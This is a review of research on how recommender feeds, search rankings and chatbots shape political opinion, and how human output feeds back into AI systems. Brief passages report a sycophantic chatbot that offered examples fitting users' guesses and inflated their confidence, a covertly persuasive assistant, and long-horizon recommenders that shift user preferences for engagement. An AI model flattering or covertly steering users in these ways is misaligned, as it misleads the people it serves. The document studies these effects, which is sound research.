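Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared short-sighted and long-horizon recommenders on the same simulated population. The long-horizon version scored 7.49 on engagement and the short-sighted one 5.71. But when judged by users' initial preferences, the long-horizon version scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. Both recommenders pushed preferences in the same direction, though the short-sighted one did so less strongly. When the researchers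 penalised the long-horizon version for shifting preferences, its score by users' initial preferences rose to 6.21, but its engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28. A company that sells advertising might not accept that loss.

In the simulation, users chose more predictably in some areas of taste, so the recommender system could gain by steering people into them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real settings may lack this feature. Politics could have it, if committed partisans click more reliably than people with mixed views. But someone who has given up on politics and watches only cookery videos is also predictable, so the incentive is a reason to expect some shift in preferences, but not a shift in any particular direction.

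A direct test would give real users either a short-sighted or a long-horizon recommender and measure their preferences away from the platform. The live experiments below address the easier question of whether changing a ranking changes people's political attitudes at all.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 American election, Meta let a team of academics alter the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users for three months. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one experiment, with more than 20,000 people on each platform, in which some users got a feed with the newest posts first instead of the usual algorithm. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their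 political attitudes and level of polarization did not detectably change.

A second experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants saw far less political news and knew less about recent events, but again their opinions did not change significantly. The third experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), cut the content that 23,377 users saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. Those users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but the change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including their views of the candidates.

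These results are a serious problem for the idea that feeds quickly make people more extreme, because the samples were large, the feeds were real, and what people saw changed substantially. Critics have raised two main objections. One came from Michael Wagner, an academic who observed the project as an independent rapporteur. He thought the research was rigorous but called its independence "by permission", since Meta's staff knew what data existed and the outside researchers had to rely on them.

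Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Facebook had temporarily changed its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The comparison group therefore saw less misinformation than usual for part of the study, and readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

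The original authors stood by their findings in a reply. Random assignment supports them on one point. The two groups lived through the same weeks and differed only in their feeds, so the study is still a fair test of the algorithm Facebook was running at the time. The letter mainly weakens conclusions about the algorithm in normal months. It also gives some reason to doubt the null result on attitudes, since an effect is harder to detect when the two feeds differ less.

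Some of the 2020 researchers have defended the sceptical view more broadly. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that most people see little problematic content, that algorithms are not largely responsible for what they do see, and that social media is not a primary cause of polarization.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests another reason why the Meta tests found so little. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users in the summer of 2023 to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. They ran the study without X's cooperation, and 4,965 users completed it. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the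 algorithm on as well as off.

Switching it on moved opinion to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

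The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. That is more than three times what Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks with their covertly persuasive assistant, though the two studies measured different opinions. Party loyalty and feelings towards the parties didn't change. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unaffected.

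Switching the algorithm off shifted the same index by only 0.017 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. This half of the experiment had three times as many participants as the other, so a small sample can't explain the difference.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of it. While using the algorithm, some people began to follow conservative activists they came across. By the end of the study, about 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account, against 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A chronological feed also shows posts from followed accounts, so people keep seeing these posts after the algorithm is turned off. The share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher at the end of the study for people who had switched to the algorithm than for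 those who had not.

This is a small version of the data path, within one person's account. The ranking influenced what someone wanted to read, the platform recorded the new preference as a follow, and the follow shaped later feeds. If the same thing happened on Facebook, the people whom Guess and colleagues moved to a chronological feed still had friends, pages and groups they had found through years of algorithmic ranking. The study's null result would then show that three months without the algorithm doesn't undo its earlier influence, not that there had been none.

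Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that people on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were somewhat older, better educated and keener on news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much they liked to control what they saw.

It is also unclear which part of the feed changed people's minds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, a fairly small difference. News organisations' share was much lower in the algorithmic feed (11.3% against 26.7%), while political activists' share was higher (27.3% against 21.5%). The shift from news organisations to activists might matter more than the tilt to the right, but switching feeds changed everything at once. The experiment also doesn't show whether the tilt came from the pursuit of engagement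 or from choices the company made, although posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Other researchers have reordered feeds themselves, using browser extensions that change the ranking before the user sees it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with hostile political posts on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published under a new title in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and posts with at least four counted as hostile. For a week after a three-day baseline, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and inserted extra ones for others.

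People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their comparison group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that Americans' feelings took about three years to change by that much. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey. The change in warmth might fade too, since that survey came the day after the experiment ended.

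*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The study followed 9,386 people for up to six months, from before the 2024 election until early 2025. One ranking promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion and demoted insults and outrage. Another added stories from 95 news sources of varied political leanings. Together, the five rankings reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between participants' feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because participants felt less warmly towards their own party.

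The effect is very small, and only three of the ten planned outcomes, including this one, reached statistical significance. The extra news made no detectable difference to what people knew about current events. But all five rankings shifted hostility in the same direction, and the change resembles what Piccardi and colleagues found. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones.

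Neither experiment suggests that companies need hostile posts to keep people on their platforms. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement. In the longer experiment, people spent about 20 seconds less a day on Facebook and about 20 seconds more on X. Since the researchers' changes increased time on X, its own ranking was probably not the best possible for keeping people there. Real recommenders may be much worse at maximizing engagement than simulated ones.

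Ranking may also affect what people think others believe. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an experiment in which 2,000 American partisans each used one of three feeds on the social network Bluesky for eight weeks during the 2024 campaign. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the feed ranked by engagement amplified toxic political posts. A feed that gave extreme users less weight reduced those posts without making the platform less enjoyable. The researchers argue that engagement ranking makes partisans seem more hostile to one another than they are. If so, the hidden views in Wihbey's argument would be even less likely to surface.

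### A copy of YouTube

Critics have accused YouTube of leading viewers towards ever more extreme videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this on a site they built to look like YouTube, using real YouTube videos and recommendations. Their four experiments involved 8,883 people. In three of the experiments, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, some people got three recommendations that agreed with it and one that didn't, while others got two of each.

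The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched, but they shifted opinions in only two groups, both in the third experiment. Conservatives who got slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 further to the right on a policy scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 further to the right. In a fourth experiment, some people were shown increasingly extreme videos, and their attitudes did not change substantially either.

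However, the slanted recommendations changed what people watched only slightly. They raised the share of like-minded videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and the share that conservatives chose by 12, or about a quarter to half of one extra video over four choices. The first video, which the researchers assigned, did affect moderates' opinions, so the videos could persuade people. But the modest change in recommendations didn't alter viewing enough to affect opinions in a session that lasted 23 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from years of viewing, or on small groups who are especially susceptible.

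### Why the results seem to conflict

| Experiment | Change to the ranking | Length | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest posts first on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | Time spent, content seen | Political attitudes, polarization |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content on Facebook | 3 months | Content seen | Eight attitudes |
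| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on, X | 7 weeks | Policy priorities, views on current events | Party loyalty, feelings towards parties |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off, X | 7 weeks | Nothing significant in attitudes | Policy views, party loyalty, feelings towards parties |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added, X | 1 week | Feelings towards the other party | Engagement |
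| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, three platforms | Up to 6 months | Feelings towards parties (slightly) | News knowledge, support for violence |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted recommendations, copy of YouTube | 23 minutes | Videos chosen | Most policy views |

The findings conflict much less when each outcome is considered separately. Piccardi and colleagues altered posts that were hostile to the other party, and feelings about the other party changed. X's algorithm showed people more conservative and activist content, and their views on issues in the news changed. A chronological feed changes several things at once. On Facebook, it showed people more untrustworthy content and less incivility, which could have pushed opinion in different directions. The results are compatible with the idea that people respond modestly to what a ranking shows them more of, and that changing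 the ranking has no clear political effect if the change has no clear political content.

Timing probably also matters. The Meta experiments ran through the end of a presidential campaign. Kalla and Broockman found that even direct attempts at persuasion had an average effect of about zero at that stage. The X experiment took place in a summer without a national election and covered newer issues, such as the Trump investigations, on which fewer people had fixed opinions. X had also changed owners less than a year before. The two studies in 2024 did find effects close to an election, but on feelings rather than on votes or policy views.

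The length of the experiments doesn't readily explain their results, since the one-week experiment found an effect and the three-month ones did not. Participants' earlier use of algorithmic feeds may matter more. Someone who has used one for ten years may already have been influenced about as much as they will be, and removing the algorithm for a few months leaves most of its past influence in place. All these experiments also changed the feeds of only a small sample, while participants' friends, the news and the politicians stayed as they were. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking, partly because people who post for a living would adapt to it, but their experiment couldn't test that.

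The X result matters most for the proposed loop because it concerns policy preferences and a ranking that a company actually used. But it comes from a single experiment on one platform in one summer. The null results make it unlikely that every engagement-based feed has a strong and rapid effect on opinion. They don't rule out a slow effect, or a lasting one that happens mostly when people first start using a feed.

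### Search rankings and what people click

Search engines also rank what they show, and people tend to click results near the top. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read about election candidates on a mock search engine. They could all open the same web pages, but some saw pages favouring one candidate first, while others saw pages favouring a rival first. A biased order could raise the number of people supporting the favoured candidate by 20% or more, and many participants showed no sign of noticing the bias.

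The 20% is a relative figure, so if 50 of 100 people supported a candidate before searching, 60 would afterwards. As in Epstein's later work on answer boxes, the American participants were choosing between Australian politicians they knew little about. The Indian participants were voters in a real election in 2014, and the effect on them was smaller. These experiments are good evidence that the order of search results can change people's preferences when they start with almost no information. They don't show that any search engine had ranked candidates this way, or that the effect would last through months of news and advertising from both sides.

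In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Robertson and his colleagues studied Google itself, using browser extensions to record which results American volunteers saw and which they clicked during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The news that people chose to read was more partisan, and more often unreliable, than the news Google had shown them. Liu and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern on their copy of YouTube, where liberals and conservatives picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance would predict.

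Users' choices are therefore a competing explanation for much of what critics attribute to ranking. They may also act as an anchor in the sense of the mathematical models, because an algorithm has difficulty shifting the views of a person who keeps picking the same kind of source. But choices can only do this if they are independent of earlier rankings, and some choices on X were not. Users also affect what they see through their search terms. Someone who types in the wording of a false headline will often find the pages that repeat it. Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who searched online to check false news stories became more likely to believe them, especially when the search returned poor sources.

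People can choose from a list of links, but an AI-written answer at the top of the page makes much of that choice for them. The finding that people click on more partisan news than Google shows them may therefore be a poor guide to how they will use search from now on.

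## Studies that follow the loop through more than one turn

Most experiments on AI and opinion stop after measuring a change in people. To observe the loop, researchers have to use what those people then say or do to change the AI system or the examples it supplies, and show the result to people again. A test of the political claim would also need a question people have preferences about, real participants, and an AI system that actually learns from them. Each of the main attempts lacks at least one of these.

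### A small bias that grew inside a machine

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) passed a bias from people to a machine and then to other people. In the first stage, 50 people saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad. Participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a bias of about 3 percentage points, and most of it came from their early trials.

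The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65.3% of new arrays as sad. In the third stage, 50 new people gave their own answer to each array, saw the program's answer, and could then change theirs. Before they began working with the program, they had judged 49.9% of arrays sad. Over 300 trials with it, their first answers averaged 56.3% sad, reaching 61.4% in the last block. They gave these first answers before seeing the program's answer to the same array, so they had learned its bias and weren't just copying.

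When people took the program's place, the bias didn't grow. A second group studied the first group's answers and then called 54.8% of new arrays sad, which was not significantly different from the first group's figure. A third group saw the second group's answers and became no more biased than before. People also changed their answer about 33% of the time when the program disagreed with them, but only 11% when another person did.

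Part of this difference came from the label. When Glickman and Sharot presented human answers as an AI's, the share of arrays that participants called sad rose from 49.0% in the first block to 54.6% in the last. This is a problem for proposals, such as Wihbey's, to make AI news easy to recognise, because people who think a machine is better than they are at a task may follow an answer more when they know it came from one.

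The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. Suppose some arrays give almost no clue, and people call them sad 53% of the time. A program that always answers "sad" will match people 53% of the time, while one that answers in the same proportions as people will match them only about 50% of the time. So a program trained to match people as often as possible will always answer "sad", even though people only slightly favor that answer. The researchers checked this by training the program on random answers with a 3-point tilt toward "sad", and it called every array sad. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same tilt, its bias stayed at 3 points.

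Political opinions are noisy too, so software that always gives the most likely answer could turn a 53–47 split into a single view. A language model that samples words in proportion to their probability wouldn't necessarily do this, but developers might bring the effect back by tuning it towards the answers most raters prefer.

The bias rose from 3 points in the first group to 11 points in the last group's final block, which looks like a loop gain of nearly 4. If that gain held, the bias would nearly quadruple with each turn. But the experiment covered only one turn, because nobody retrained the program on the last group's answers. A gain that high also couldn't last long, since the share of "sad" answers can't exceed 100%. The last group saw the program's answer on every trial, whereas when people worked alone, most of their bias disappeared with practice.

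The same process can also make people more accurate. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points after they worked with a program that was always correct. Working with a program that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more, but the measured influence of the two was equal.

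In one experiment, researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator, for pictures of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six photographs of people of different races and sexes. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% of the time afterward. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns instead didn't change significantly. This task is closer to public knowledge than judging faces is, but the experiment tests only the influence link, because the participants' choices weren't fed back into the generator.

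These experiments used real people, and in the first, a program learned from human answers. But none of the tasks was political or asked what people wanted. Glickman and Sharot also leave open whether the bias lasts. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with advice from an AI system that was wrong about one kind of sample, and then classified more samples without it. Their later errors on that kind of sample show how much of the bias they had kept. A warning about AI error reduced this remaining bias. Both phases were part of one task, so the experiment can't show whether such a bias would last for months.

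### AI ideas in chains of human ideas

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked 844 people from 48 countries for creative uses of everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Participants were placed in chains that ran for 20 turns, and saw example ideas before giving their own. In some chains, all the examples came from the people just before them, while in others a few or many came from ChatGPT. Each new idea then became an example for the next people in the chain.

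The human-only chains became the most uniform, contrary to the expectation that AI makes people think alike. Their ideas grew more similar from turn to turn, probably because people kept borrowing from one another. In chains with many AI ideas, this convergence disappeared, and the ideas were more varied overall. A few AI ideas made little or no difference. The AI ideas didn't make people's own ideas more creative, however many there were.

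Ashkinaze and colleagues had generated the AI ideas in advance, so people's ideas went to other people but not back to the AI. The AI therefore acted like an anchor in the mathematical models, because it kept supplying material that the group hadn't influenced. An AI that learned from each chain might have repeated the group's favourite ideas back to it. In this setting, a model that never updates, which Wihbey would call anachronistic, could be safer than one that learns.

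Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, let AI respond to what people had written. They arranged 25 positions in a grid and began with a short story about a man called John, whose cat is playing with his missing key. In each of 25 rounds, a person or GPT-4o filled each position, picked a story from a neighbouring position and elaborated on it. When AI filled every position, the stories were varied at first but grew more alike, and many drifted towards space and dreams. When people and AI each filled half the positions, diversity began low but was the highest of any condition by the final rounds. People tended to keep John and his key, while the AI tended to invent, and the combination kept producing new stories.

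What people contribute may also matter. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) tested writing chains in which AI did every step except one. Stories stayed more varied when a person wrote the plan or made the final revision. When a person only gave feedback on AI drafts, the stories were as uniform as those with no human involvement. The human ratings that developers use in training are closer to feedback than to writing, so they might add little variety to a model's output, though the experiment didn't test this.

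*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to public debate because it studies opinions rather than stories. It used the same kind of grid for eight rounds on the question of whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. The AI participant was a version of Grok. In each round, participants chose the statement that the group around them would most likely accept and then reworded it. The researchers scored each statement as −1, 0 or 1 and measured polarization as the variance of the scores. It fell from about 0.99 to 0.45 in the human-only network, to 0.36 on average in AI-only networks, and to 0.20 in the mixed network.

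In the mixed network, however, the statements against the claim had disappeared. Variance falls when one side disappears as well as when opponents find common ground, so the lower variance could mean either less polarization or the beginning of lock-in. It could also mean that people had learned something, because the question is factual.

The comparison is also weak because Gaubert and colleagues ran the human-only and mixed networks once each. They ran the AI-only networks 21 times under these instructions, and the results varied enough that their average is uncertain (a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.49). Instructions also made a large difference. When the researchers told AI agents to give their own opinion instead of the group's, the AI-only networks ended at 0.57. The human participants never gave their own opinions, and the researchers deliberately avoided divisive political topics.

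### Loops inside one conversation

A chatbot's next reply depends on what the user has written, so a small loop can run within minutes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested one in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Sycophantic AI tends to tell users what they want to hear, which in this study meant offering examples that fitted the user's guess instead of the true rule. With a GPT model that had no special instructions, users' confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. Users also found it harder to discover the rule from the AI's examples than from random examples of the rule. This is the double counting that Qiu and colleagues describe, on the scale of one person.

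The result was different when people argued about public questions. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) gave each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement, and others debated a chatbot that had taken a position. People's opinions barely moved, but the chatbot's position moved substantially towards theirs. Both shifted more when the chatbot had personal information about the user.

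In this experiment, people changed the AI much more than the AI changed them, the opposite of what most accounts of the loop suggest. A chatbot that drifts towards whoever is talking to it would tend to preserve a population's disagreements rather than pull everyone towards one view. The drift also ends with the conversation, unless the company stores the conversation for later chats or trains on it.

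### A hundred simulated citizens

Qiu and colleagues tested whether opinions in ordinary language lock in, as beliefs do in their theorem, by simulating 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each simulated person started with an opinion from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The four topics were whether public discourse had become stupider since Donald Trump's first election, whether population decline would be good for the young, whether the *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was a disaster, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring.

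In each round, an "authority" that ran on the same model read everyone's opinions and summarized them. The simulated people, who believed the authority was an expert, consulted it and revised their views. Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1, with extreme positions taken from the forum at the two ends. On the Ginsburg question, opinions began in two camps and averaged about 0.5, and after 200 rounds they were tightly bunched around 0.9. Opinions on all four topics ended near 0.9 or 0.1, and the result held across eight runs.

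Plain averaging can't explain this. In a DeGroot model where everyone's opinion has equal weight, a group that starts with an average of 0.5 ends up at 0.5. Something in the language models must have pushed opinions away from the middle. The authority may have favoured whichever view was slightly more popular, much as the program in the faces experiment did. Or the model may have had a bias that affected opinions each time it restated them. This second explanation is hard to rule out when the same model simulates both the public and the authority. Separating the two explanations would require running the same simulated public with an authority that never read its opinions.

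The simulation covered political topics, but the return link was built into its set-up, and no real people took part. The simulated people had no influences from outside the simulation and received no new evidence, whereas real people also hear from friends and opponents, and the effects of persuasion on them fade.

Two other papers also study loops without human participants. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), AI agents' earlier choices become recommendations that shape later ones. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests a remedy for double counting. For three rounds, simulated people repeated a report that had come from an AI and added no new evidence. Models trained to take account of where reports came from showed 65–77% less drift and error in one model family and 79–91% less in another. That supports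 the idea that tracking sources weakens the loop, although the program always knew which reports were repeats and developers seldom would.

| Study | Real people | Subject | Did it measure preferences? | How people's output reached the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot | Yes | Faces | No | One round of training |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Yes | Uses for objects | No | It didn't |
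| Shiiku and colleagues | Yes | Short stories | No | The AI read neighbours' latest stories |
| Gaubert and colleagues | Yes | Red meat and health | No | The AI read neighbours' latest statements |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | Controversial public questions | Yes | Within one conversation |
| Qiu and colleagues, simulation | No | Mostly American politics | Only simulated opinions | The AI read all opinions every round |

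The AI-only story networks and the simulated public both became more uniform, while mixed groups of people and AI kept or gained variety in two of the three experiments that measured it. Simulations that use language models in place of people may therefore overstate convergence. But the AI in the mixed groups was never trained on what the group produced, so those experiments may understate convergence in settings where it is.

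### What people typed into ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence outside the laboratory in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models. It covers a year of use on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. They removed conversations that looked automated and analysed only what users typed. They reasoned that if the loop narrows people's ideas, users should raise a narrower range of concepts over time, and the narrowing should speed up whenever a newly trained version of the model arrives.

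A language model first extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, such as "climate change" or "government research". Software then sorted these into a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader clusters nearer the root. The main analysis kept only the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. Its measure of diversity is

D = (log T − log A) / log T.

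T is the number of concepts in the whole tree. A is T divided by the size of the smallest cluster that contains both concepts in a pair, averaged over all pairs of concepts from users' messages. If every pair is unrelated, only the whole tree contains both concepts, so A is 1 and D is 1. If all the concepts are identical, D is 0. In a tree of a million concepts, D would be 0.5 if the smallest cluster for every pair had a thousand members.

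The formula makes D very sensitive to exact repetition. Suppose 99% of pairs in the same tree were completely unrelated and the other 1% were identical. A would be about 10,000, and D would fall to 0.33. A war or an election that prompted many users to ask about the same thing could therefore lower D considerably, even if their other questions stayed as varied as before.

Diversity of concepts is also an uncertain proxy for lock-in. It measures which subjects people raise, not which views they hold, so it can't show whether one view dominates. Two people who ask about abortion from opposite sides raise the same concept. A population could therefore score low while divided over three subjects, or score high while agreeing about three hundred. In the simulation, diversity fell on the way to lock-in, which shows that lock-in can reduce diversity but not that a fall in diversity usually means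 lock-in.

To test whether new versions affected diversity, the researchers used a regression kink design. They fitted one curve to diversity before each switch and another after it, then checked whether the slope changed abruptly at the switch. Most other influences, such as the gradual arrival of new kinds of users, change smoothly and so shouldn't produce a kink on that exact date. The researchers repeated the analysis with five other measures or selections of messages.

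| Question | Main measure | The five alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Trend among GPT-4 users | Fell | Mostly fell |
| Trend among GPT-3.5 users | Rose | Some fell, some rose |
| Slope at the switch to GPT-4-0125 | Turned downwards | Broadly the same |
| Slope at the switch to GPT-3.5-0613 | Turned downwards | Broadly the same |
| Slope at the switch to GPT-3.5-0125 | Turned downwards | Only one significant; one pointed upwards |
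| Change within heavy users after switches | Fell, not significant (p = 0.07) | All fell; two significant |

The downward kinks are the strongest part of the evidence, since they appear on the main measure at all three switches. The long-run trends are harder to reconcile with a general narrowing. On moral, political and religious concepts, GPT-4 conversations became less diverse while GPT-3.5 conversations became more diverse. People may have used the two models for different tasks, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large gap on these subjects. They also suggest that users may discover more uses for chatbots over time, which would raise diversity.

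The last row of the table comes from a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, between 181 and 272 people depending on the measure. It compares each person's messages before and after version switches, adjusting for time, language, conversation length and other factors. This guards against the possibility that a new version merely attracted different users. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant (the p-values were 0.03, 0.04, 0.07, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.98). The researchers treat those two measures as secondary because they ignore how closely related two topics are. The six measures also overlap heavily, so their agreement on direction is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. This analysis tests for a step down after each switch, while the kink design tests for a change of slope, so neither directly confirms the other.

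Even a clear kink at a switch would not show what caused it. A new version may have learned from newer web text and newer human ratings, but developers may also have changed which questions it refuses, how long its answers are, how well it writes code, or how much text it can take in. Any of these changes could affect what people ask. If a new version refused more questions about religion, for example, users might stop asking them, and diversity would fall even if the developers had used no new human data. An update might also leave the original training text as it was and change only the later adjustments. The regression uses only the date of the switch, so it cannot separate the effects of changes made on that date.

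The WildChat test also covers only one step of the loop, a change in users when the model version changes. It doesn't show that an earlier version had influenced people, or that the next one had learned from them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations may never have entered OpenAI's training data. They argue that this doesn't matter as long as WildChat users resemble ChatGPT users in general. That is reasonable for describing what people type, but it still only assumes that later versions learn from it. They also say they aren't yet certain why diversity dropped.

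## How much public knowledge passes through AI, and what returns to it

Researchers can measure how many people receive information through AI much more easily than how much of those people's reaction reaches the next system. Pollsters can ask people what they use, and auditors can put the same question to a chatbot many times. But only AI companies know exactly what they train on, and they publish little about it.

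### Who gets news from chatbots

The share of people who get news from chatbots depends heavily on the wording of the question. In August 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people whether they got news this way "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never". *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 35% of adults did so at least rarely, but only 3% often.

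Other pollsters asked about narrower or broader habits. The polling centre AP-NORC asked about information on the government for *State of the Facts 2026*. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers politics in general. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) covers only the November midterms.

| Survey (2026) | What people said they did with chatbots | Share of US adults |
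|---|---|---|
| Verasight, April | Ever inform themselves about politics | About 44% |
| Haner, August | Ever get news | 35% |
| Haner, August | Get news at least sometimes | 15% |
| AP-NORC, July–August | Get information about the government at least once a day | 11% |
| Van Green, October | Look for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| AP-NORC, July–August | Check midterm news there before anywhere else | 4% |
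| Haner, August | Prefer them as a way of getting news | 1% |

AP-NORC's 11% for daily use looks high beside Pew's 3% for "often", since most people would describe a daily habit as "often". One possible reason is that people count a question about a tax form as information about the government but not as news. Pew's own figures differ too. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13% of adults said in February that they used chatbots for getting news, well below the 35% in August. Some of the difference may be growth, but the August question also included people who do this rarely.

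The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier, while 1% call AI their main news source. Press Gazette notes that weekly use did not rise in the United Kingdom or the United States. Pew, however, found that the share of Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% to 15%, so the American trend is less certain than either survey alone suggests.

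Most people who use chatbots for news already follow the news closely. Weekly use is 18% among the heaviest news consumers and 7% among people who get news once a day. This probably limits chatbots' influence on preferences for now, since people who follow the news closely are harder to persuade. But a third of users ask chatbots to judge how reliable a news source is. The answers help them decide which other sources to believe, so a chatbot's effect could extend well beyond the stories it summarises.

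### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Eight percent of American adults, or roughly 21 million people, used chatbots for election information. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of them looked up candidates' positions and 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere. Forty percent, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to decide whom to vote for. The subgroup had only 427 respondents, so the 40% figure could be off by almost six points.

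One such voter was Jeremiah Hain, a Los Angeles psychotherapist who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he had used ChatGPT to help pick candidates for mayor and other offices because he had no time for his usual research. He then made a TikTok video urging others to do the same. However, Verasight found that 63% of Americans were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide their vote.

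*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* argues that AI information could decide close races, partly because its users are disproportionately young and from ethnic minorities, groups that have been among the most persuadable. That is possible, but seems unlikely in a national contest. Even if all 8% had a conversation as persuasive as those in the British experiments, and every chatbot pushed the same way, average opinion would move by only about 0.15 points out of 100 once the effect had faded as it did there. AI information is more likely to decide local races like those on Hain's ballot, since voters often know almost nothing about the candidates.

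### Summaries that nobody asked for

Far more people come across AI summaries in search results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults say they see them at least sometimes. The share who say they see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year, though people may partly be noticing them more. Six in ten told Pew in February that they read them.

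These figures cover searches of every kind, but Google does not show AI Overviews for some news searches. The Reuters Institute found that certain queries about breaking or developing stories returned links to news reports instead, while background questions about the same events did return AI Overviews. Someone who searches for the latest on a war may therefore get journalists' reports, while someone who searches for its causes gets an AI summary. If anything, background questions are the better opportunity to influence opinion.

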